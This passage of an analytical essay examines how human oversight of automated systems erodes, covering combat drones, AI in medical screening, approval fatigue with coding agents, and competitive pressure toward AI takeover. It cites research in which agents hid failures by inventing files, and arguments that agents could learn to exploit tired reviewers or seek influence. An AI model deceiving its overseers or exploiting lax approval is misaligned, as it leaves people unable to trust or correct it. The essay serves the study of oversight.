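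The cable can snag on obstacles, and the drone can't safely circle or double back. It must also carry the spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives or a larger battery. Several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using cable drones. When he wrote, a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a comparable radio drone. A guidance module adds only a fraction of that cost.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* reports that Russia put fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls through a cable, into large-scale use and in 2025 used them to control roads leading to Pokrovsk and other Ukrainian towns. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had turned out to be far more effective than AI targeting. Machines therefore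 do not displace people simply because they are cheaper, since a more effective weapon can return control of the last ten seconds of an attack to the pilot.

Ukraine also bought many more fiber-optic drones. In under four months of 2026, it delivered 92 percent of its 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. At that pace, full-year deliveries would be nearly triple the 2025 total. The defence ministry had changed how it bought the drones because the price of key components fluctuated sharply.

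Cable control and autonomous software both spread because each works where the other has trouble. The Isegoria interview gives the reach of the newer Russian cables as up to 25 or 30 km, far too short for a drone hunting convoys 200 km behind the front. At that distance, an army needs a radio relay, a satellite link or software that can finish the attack alone. Closer in, a pilot with a clear picture can pick out a doorway or follow a vehicle that confuses a tracking program. An army with both kinds of drone can also rely on one when cable for the other runs short or the enemy learns to fool its software.

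The cable is good evidence that jamming alone does not force armies to remove the pilot from an attack, but only for attacks at short range. Armies apparently chose it because it worked, not to preserve human judgement. Each drone on a cable also needs its own pilot, which will become a bigger drawback if software lets one person direct several drones.

### One pilot, one drone and a growing staff

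By mid-2026, drone attacks completed without a pilot had not become normal practice. CSIS reports in *Defining Autonomy* that a typical FPV strike still needed three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, an operator watching sensors and jamming, an engineer preparing the explosive, and a commander who decided whether to attack. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, were still limited to small experiments at the time of CSIS's earlier study.

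Automated final guidance saves a pilot little time. A mission by Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to impact in good conditions, so ten seconds of automated steering saves about 1 percent of that. For one pilot to run several drones, software would also have to handle most of the flight and the search. A company called The Fourth Law planned to automate target recognition, navigation without GPS, take-off and landing, so that the pilot would eventually only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. CSIS did not find such a system in use.

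If one pilot can oversee several drones at once, the pilot could have much less time for each decision. If ten drones found targets in the same minute, one person would have six seconds for each, even under a rule that a human must approve every attack.

So far, drone forces have grown as drones have improved. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's military, made up 2.5 percent of its personnel in June 2026 and received credit for 35 percent of hits on enemy targets, according to Radio Svoboda. Soldiers outside this branch also fly drones. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Earlier in the year, Ukraine's commander-in-chief had put them at about 60 percent of firepower, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s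 Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*. These officials measured different things and had reason to advertise success, so the figures do not form a trend.

At a success rate of 20 percent, Ukraine would need about 4.1 million drones to make the 819,737 strikes it counted in 2025. At 75 percent, it would need only 1.1 million and far fewer crews. Yet its drone forces planned to expand dramatically in 2026 rather than make the same number of strikes with fewer people. This fits Woods's law of stretched systems and resembles the growth of the Predator's staff. The forces would probably have grown to meet the war's demands even without AI guidance, and adding pilots does not necessarily give each one more control over an attack.

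### The US Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States plans to reorganise its drone forces. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force" (Xinhua, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*, 2026). It would be the military's 12th combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Hegseth also said it would have "service-like authorities", presumably some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and train people. Each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

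The announced purpose of the Autonomous Warfare Command is mainly to get equipment into use faster. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology. According to a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". This wording covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, and does not mention which decisions a machine may make or who must approve an attack.

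Those rules may come later. When members of Congress proposed a similar command in June, an official said it would provide "guardrails" and authorities, including for testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. In April, US Southern Command had already created a smaller body with nearly the same name, separate from Hegseth's.

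The new command is not yet fully established. The Pentagon intends to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it partly operating by 1 October. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that in October the start-up money depended on a budget bill that might not pass.

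The memo also calls for directions to the services on career fields in robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need specialists for years. It is harder to predict how much control they will have. "Winning the cost exchange" means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. A guidance module that turns more flights into hits improves the ratio of those costs, as does a pilot who can direct several drones. The ratio does not include harm to bystanders, so commanders who judge drones by it alone would see little value in a pilot's decision to call off an attack.

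## 2023 to 2026: AI assistants and software agents in civilian work

Hospitals and software companies are freer than armies to choose which tasks people should keep, because they face no enemy who can exploit a slow decision. They can also compare the same work done with and without AI. Some of the best evidence on whether AI weakens the abilities of the people who oversee it comes from these workplaces.

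### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and marks anything suspicious. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 for a trial in which the date of an examination determined whether it was done with or without the software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

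Zhou (2025), a specialist, summarizes the study's figures in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The data are compatible with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

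Because this was an observational study, something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also says it is unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI.

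The result is harder to dismiss because the share of women among the patients fell from 62 to 55 percent. Doctors find more adenomas in men, so this difference alone should have raised the detection rate. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers still found the odds of detecting an adenoma to be 31 percent lower. However, detection of advanced adenomas barely changed, and the doctors found eight cancers after the change and six before, so the missed growths were probably mostly less dangerous.

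Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, so the doctors may instead have changed a habit, such as how widely they moved their eyes across the screen. An earlier study found that people's eyes move less when the software is on.

A Norwegian trial came close to testing whether a habit returns once the software is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

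| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors seem to have learned little from it. Their combined rate rose mainly because the doctors who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. If each doctor had kept their original rate, the group would still have reached almost 36 percent.

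The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. They also used a different measure, which leaves out the small polyps that the Polish doctors may have been missing. Some of the less experienced doctors in their study did few examinations in the last phase.

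A Japanese study found that unassisted detection kept improving over three years of contact with AI. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it, and suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may simply have had more cancer.

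If the Polish effect is real, whether AI helps a clinic depends on how often the clinic uses it. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. A clinic that gained those eight percentage points with the software on and lost six with it off would raise its overall detection rate only if it used AI in more than 43 percent of examinations.

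Budzyń and colleagues also asked whether such trials overstate the benefit, because some doctors in the unassisted groups may already have been accustomed to AI. If the true gain were only two points, the clinic would need to use AI in more than 75 percent of examinations. Either way, a clinic whose doctors depended on the software would do worse if it switched the software off, as step four of the argument predicts. Zhou's own unit at Stanford stopped using the software without such trouble, after a three-month trial in which detection was 40.1 percent with AI and 41.8 percent without it.

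### One radiologist instead of two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual double reading.

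Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers that screening found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening round. The readings per woman are calculated from the trial's totals.

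| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI in the trial did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could be due to chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on that measure.

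Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the patient. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how much patients benefited from earlier detection.

MASAI is a strong example of a machine reducing human work without making the result worse. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and Jessie Gommers, the lead author of the final analysis, said the results did not support replacing staff, according to AJMC, a US journal of managed care. The software took over one decision, whether a woman's scan got a second reader.

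Clinics decide how to use the time saved. With the same staff and the same number of women, radiologists could spend about 80 percent more time on each reading. A clinic could also keep the time per reading unchanged and employ fewer radiologists or screen more women. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

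When only one person reads a mammogram, nobody else can catch a mistake that the software encourages. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced. In another experiment, ten British readers caught 71 percent of the cancers that the software had missed when they worked unaided, but only 39 percent when they used the software.

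Both experiments included far more errors than a clinic would see. MASAI's results also already include the harm from such mistakes, because a cancer that a radiologist missed after trusting the software would appear among the interval cancers. During the trial, the benefits outweighed that harm. But the published results don't show whether radiologists who work this way for ten years will still read mammograms as well without the software, or whether new radiologists will learn to read them well without it.

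AI has not helped doctors in the same way when they work out a diagnosis. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, although somebody had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to write down. A hospital manager who overlooked this could conclude that the doctor is now the weak part of the system. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Bainbridge made the same point about supervising a computer that decides better than its operator, but the trial did not test it.

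### Learning to program with an assistant

All the Polish doctors had learned their skill before the software arrived. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised study for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, on people who use AI while they are still learning. Fifty-two programmers, most of them early in their careers, completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask an AI assistant for help with the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it.

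The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked by hand, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, roughly three-quarters of the programmers who worked by hand did better than the average AI user. The gap was largest in finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs most when reviewing a machine's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

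Some people in the AI group did well, mainly those who asked the assistant to explain things. Those who handed it the whole task tended to score badly. People chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask questions. The study also covered only one short task and tested people straight afterwards. It is good evidence that people can finish a job with AI and learn less from doing it, but not that they never catch up.

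Employers describe something similar in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, mostly in software and engineering, in March and April 2026. One who works on financial software said that AI makes senior engineers much more productive but juniors less effective, because juniors don't understand the system well enough to check what the AI produces. A bank's engineering lead said that employees who leave their core thinking to AI lose the ability to judge its output. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they agree with the experiment. If companies respond by hiring fewer juniors, they may later lack seniors who can oversee the machines.

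### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out many steps for a user. A programming agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read files, write code, run it and fix what fails. Some of these steps can do damage, for instance by deleting a database. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the user a command and requires their approval before the agent runs it.

Approval prompts are frequent, and nearly all of them are for harmless commands. If a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and takes 30 seconds to check each one carefully, the checks take an hour and 40 minutes. Many people end up approving by reflex, which is known as "approval fatigue".

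Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

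The testers refused these commands 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands and did equally well late in a session.

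| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the program alone. In the complacency experiments of the 1990s, a supervisor's attention mattered less as the machine improved. Here it makes almost no difference, at least for commands as obvious as these.

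Anthropic tested its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. The testers had no stake in the code, so programmers may be more careful with their own systems. The 89 percent figure means little without the number of false alarms, because a program that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included a block, which suggests that auto mode lets most work continue.

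Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If auto mode blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

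This is one of the closest matches to the five-step argument so far. The prompts delayed the agent, users found ways around them, and the agent's maker then removed them as the default, partly because of the delay and partly because they were failing as a safeguard. Restoring them would slow users down without making them much safer. Defending human approval would require evidence that people can review such commands well under better conditions, but testers caught only 17 percent even early in a session.

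### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Users who stop approving each action may still be monitoring the agent. Anthropic studied this in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

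Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step before the agent takes it, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong.

The figures fit that reading, but other explanations are possible. Claude Code at the time asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may come from users learning to change the settings, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. New users could also stop an action by refusing to approve it, so if Anthropic did not count refusals as interruptions, the 5 percent figure understates how often they intervene.

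Whether interrupting is as good as approving depends on the action. A user who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it, which is the problem Wiener described of a correction that comes too late. Interrupting also requires somebody to be there. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Until then, nobody supervises the agents' work except for whatever auto mode refers back to a person.

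People may oversee an agent better if they judge its plans and results instead of its commands. Users rejected 39 percent of plans, so they were evidently reading at least some of them. But many of those rejections were probably about what the user wanted, not about safety, and a plan doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Results also take time to review. Business customers who used auto mode proposed about 25 percent more code changes. If the same people review them in the same number of hours, each change gets about 20 percent less time.

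Users who approve fewer individual actions may be overseeing the agent in a different way, by watching it and interrupting, and this may work better for reversible tasks. But Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in permission prompts. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on users who watch and interrupt, so their higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch more of the mistakes that matter.

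### Could agents learn from tired approval?

Approval fatigue would be more serious if it also changed the agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that it could. They describe a loop in which using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, and developers then train new agents on those people's approvals.

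Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, and they often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. A tired user may accept a doubtful plan because it reads well, when an alert user might have questioned it. If the developer counts that approval as success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give users even less reason to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, because approval is easy to measure but does not always mean that the agent acted correctly.

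| Link in the loop | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens skills | Mixed: one observational study in medicine, not repeated in Norway, and one short experiment on learning to program |
| People review less carefully as prompts pile up | Good: Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, and older experiments on complacency |
| Developers use approval as a sign of success | Partly documented: training on human ratings is common, but it is not known how much permission clicks count |
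| Training on approval makes agents invite careless approval | Conjecture for agents: the nearest evidence is from chatbots that flatter users |
| Such agents weaken users' judgement further | Conjecture |

For the fourth link, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots agreed with users more than other people would, and users preferred and trusted those chatbots more. They also cite an experiment in which agents hid failures from the people they worked for, such as by inventing files. These findings make it plausible that an agent could learn what a tired reviewer will accept, but they don't show that this has happened. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential".

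According to Anthropic, testers who had already seen 50 prompts approved about 95 percent of dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97 percent of all commands. These were different people in different conditions, but if the same rates held in one group, tired users would be almost as likely to approve a dangerous command as a typical one, and an agent trained on their approvals would learn very little about which commands are dangerous.

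Uninformative approvals fail to correct an agent, but they don't by themselves create the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which the agent learns to encourage carelessness. For that to happen, something the agent does, such as writing a smoother explanation, must also raise its approval rate. Users already approve 97 percent of commands, which leaves little room for an increase. They reject plans 39 percent of the time, so persuasive writing could raise approval much more there, and the effect may be more likely to appear.

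#### The paper's objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects on thinking are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that require the person to keep track of a whole plan. They add that users already report trouble staying attentive, that a study of essay writing found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt.

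The difference between pages and actions is a good reply to this objection. The rest of the reply is less convincing, because users' reports are not measurements and weaker connectivity during a task does not show that an ability has been lost. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since doctors there performed as well after using AI as before.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem by showing users clearer explanations and records of what the agent did. But an explanation helps only someone who still has the skill and energy to examine it, and a wrong one can make people trust a bad decision more. A better display also can't give a reviewer a break or a lighter workload. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers as well as developers to act, with measures that range from planted errors to regular practice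 without AI.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably align AI systems with what people want. Supporters of oversight reply that nobody has shown this to be possible, that laws and safety rules require oversight now, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes. They argue that training on users' preferences won't fix this by itself, because users often prefer the fluent and agreeable answers that make them less careful.

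Mitchell and colleagues add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which makes it less likely that people will correct a model's faults. This also weakens their own argument, because if people's approvals count for less in training, approvals from tired people do less damage and the loop weakens. The same is true if a program such as auto mode, rather than a person, approves most actions. The agent might then learn to satisfy the program, which could be better or worse depending on how well the program judges.

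Anthropic's experiment raises a possibility that the three objections leave out, that people may never have been very good at this task. Testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up. The paper's claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" explains the later fall to 5 percent but not the low starting rate.

### Releasing people as confidence grows

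Some organisations plan from the start to reduce the human role. In the study by Bosch and colleagues, a consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry strongly supported keeping humans in the loop at first, but expected to "incrementally release the human" once there was enough confidence in the system. Practitioners in educational technology and in software modernisation also expected people to move from approving the AI's work to supervising it. An automotive architect thought AI would take over much of the routine checking, leaving people to define what the product should be.

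These are expectations rather than results, and the researchers chose the 18 people for variety, so their answers can't show how common the view is. The consultant's account differs in one respect from the five-step argument, in which people leave because they are in the way. The consultant expects them to leave because the machine has been shown to work, which is a good reason if the evidence is sound.

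The consultant also described engineers who extended the abilities of a $5 million underwater vehicle without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and an automatic fail-safe shut it down.

A period without complaints can be weak evidence that a system is reliable. To be 95 percent sure that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 actions, an organisation needs about 3,000 consecutive actions without one, assuming that reviewers notice every error. If reviewers notice only 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the organisation needs about 22,000 actions with no reported error. An organisation whose reviewers are tired will therefore become confident too quickly, and may release people on the basis of checks that barely worked.

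Two interviewees described requirements for human involvement that confidence in the systems alone would not remove. One bank's company policy requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. An architect in defence surveillance said that national law, rather than the technology, kept people in the loop by making a person responsible for lethal decisions. The architect expected the law to change quickly if a war began.

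## 2019 to 2026: whether competition forces people out

The defence architect who expected the law to change in a war assumed that an army can't keep a slow human step once its enemy has dropped one. Since 2019, several researchers on AI risk have made the same claim about companies and whole societies. Ellul thought that the more efficient method wins as soon as people compare results, and Adams thought that weapons would become too fast for people to direct. In the newer arguments, the pressure comes from rivals, so an owner may know exactly what a human check is worth and still drop it because a competitor already has.

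### Measurable goals

Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that machine learning is best at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it can more easily help a police force reduce the number of reported crimes than help it prevent crime. As such systems improve, trial and error on simple measures beats human reasoning about what people want, so the measures increasingly determine what happens. In his account, people would notice some of the damage and correct the measures, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to work out, and machines would make those too. Some states might slow this process, but they would "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

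Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence for themselves. An overseer has to understand more than these systems do to catch them, so once they can outthink people, the overseer must be a machine too, and it may also seek influence. Claude Code's auto mode is a mild early example of one machine overseeing another, though Anthropic's reason for introducing it was not that the agent had outwitted people.

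The essay offers no data, and Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He has since become more alarmed. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that in November Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Christiano evidently doesn't think falling behind is a decisive reason to keep going.

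### Selection among companies

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) described how people could lose control without anyone choosing it. Natural selection works on any population whose members differ, resemble earlier versions, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies use different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever does well. In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, people check a system's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, they drop the checks "in the name of efficiency", and companies or countries that keep them lose ground.

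How fast this happens depends on the difference in growth. Suppose firms that keep human approval grow 5 percent a year, firms without it grow 10 percent, and the second group starts with a tenth of the market. The two groups are level after

**ln(9) ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05) = 47 years**

If the firms without approval grow 50 percent a year, it takes about six years. That may be too little time for lawmakers to do much, though they could do a great deal in 47 years. If accidents cut the faster firms' growth to 4 percent, selection favours the firms that kept approval.

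One of Hendrycks's own examples shows competition rewarding safety. Microsoft's web browser, Internet Explorer, lost its users partly because of its reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Users could see those faults and switch. Competition does not reward a human check that prevents a rare accident to strangers in the same way, because the customer doesn't notice the check or suffer when it disappears.

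Hendrycks argues that competition will select for "selfish" AI systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whatever their intentions. A program that takes someone's job can qualify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. With a definition this broad, the claim that selfish systems will emerge is easy to support. The claim that they will deceive people or seek power needs a separate argument. Hendrycks argues that deception and weaker moral constraints give a system more ways to succeed, but this holds only where the people choosing between systems fail to detect the deception. He also accepts that enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

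### Institutions that need people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, considered what would happen to everyone else once machines had replaced most workers. They first asked why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, where soldiers might refuse even a dictator's orders. This need gives institutions a reason to keep people educated and reasonably content.

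The reason weakens if machines do this work, even when every machine obeys its owner. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, ordinary buyers lose influence unless somebody redistributes the income. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage. They expect states that rely on people for defence or administration to face the same pressure from rival states. They also expect people to stop learning skills that machines will soon have. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more necessary, much as in steps three and four of the argument.

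Redistribution may not solve the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, they depend on it but it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and can give less attention to the public.

Earlier machines created new tasks for workers, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over the new tasks as well. They include a simplified model in which wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, workers can infer little about their future from good wages during the transition. People might also stay rich while losing influence over the economy, so a high standard of living would not be evidence against the theory.

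The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. The theory also has difficulty explaining retired people, who do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need their children's work. No country has yet tried to do without nearly everyone's work, so the question can't be settled from history.

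#### Replies to the paper

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the paper. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he called gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, defended the same point in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the paper that the failure seemed implausible if developers could align each system with its user's intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their loyal AI advisers for warnings and have them bargain, invest and campaign on their behalf.

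One answer to Greenblatt is that companies and ministries, rather than individuals, deploy most AI systems. Once these institutions no longer need people, they may serve them less faithfully than they appear to. A loyal adviser is also of limited use to someone with no savings and no work to withhold. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether ordinary people still have property and effective votes when machines take over the work, and Greenblatt's reply is strong if they do.

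*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism in this and a similar scenario. It points out that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a gap in these accounts, because AI needs advanced chips, power stations and long supply chains, which a society in serious trouble may be unable to maintain. A breakdown would stop the process, though it would be a terrible way for people to regain control.

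The theory would be easier to test with regular measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision.

### A game with two rivals

A simple game shows the conditions under which the competition argument holds. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval or drop it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

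| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops approval | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. Each does better by dropping approval, whatever the other does. They therefore end up with 2 each, although both would have had 3 if they had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading AI companies in July.

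The table leaves out mistakes. Let c be the extra cost of errors to a side that drops approval. Its payoff is then 4 − c if the other side keeps approval and 2 − c if it doesn't. Keeping approval is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − c, and in the second if 1 > 2 − c. Both conditions reduce to

**c > 1**

Above that value, each side keeps its people because doing so serves its own interests, whatever the other side does. Competition therefore forces people out only when requiring their approval does more harm through delay than it prevents by catching errors.

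#### Speed

Greater speed makes it worse to be the only side that waits. Suppose that side now gets 0 instead of 1, and that c is 1.5. If its rival keeps approval, a side gets 3 by keeping it and 2.5 by dropping it. If its rival drops approval, a side gets 0 by keeping it and 0.5 by dropping it. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, so they can settle on both keeping approval or both dropping it. A side should keep approval only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

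In the ship example from the section on air defence, waiting for approval can mean losing the ship. If that loss counts as −10, the crew should wait only if c is above 12. A company that loses a few customers by being slow faces a much smaller loss, even if its managers also call it a matter of survival.

#### Liability

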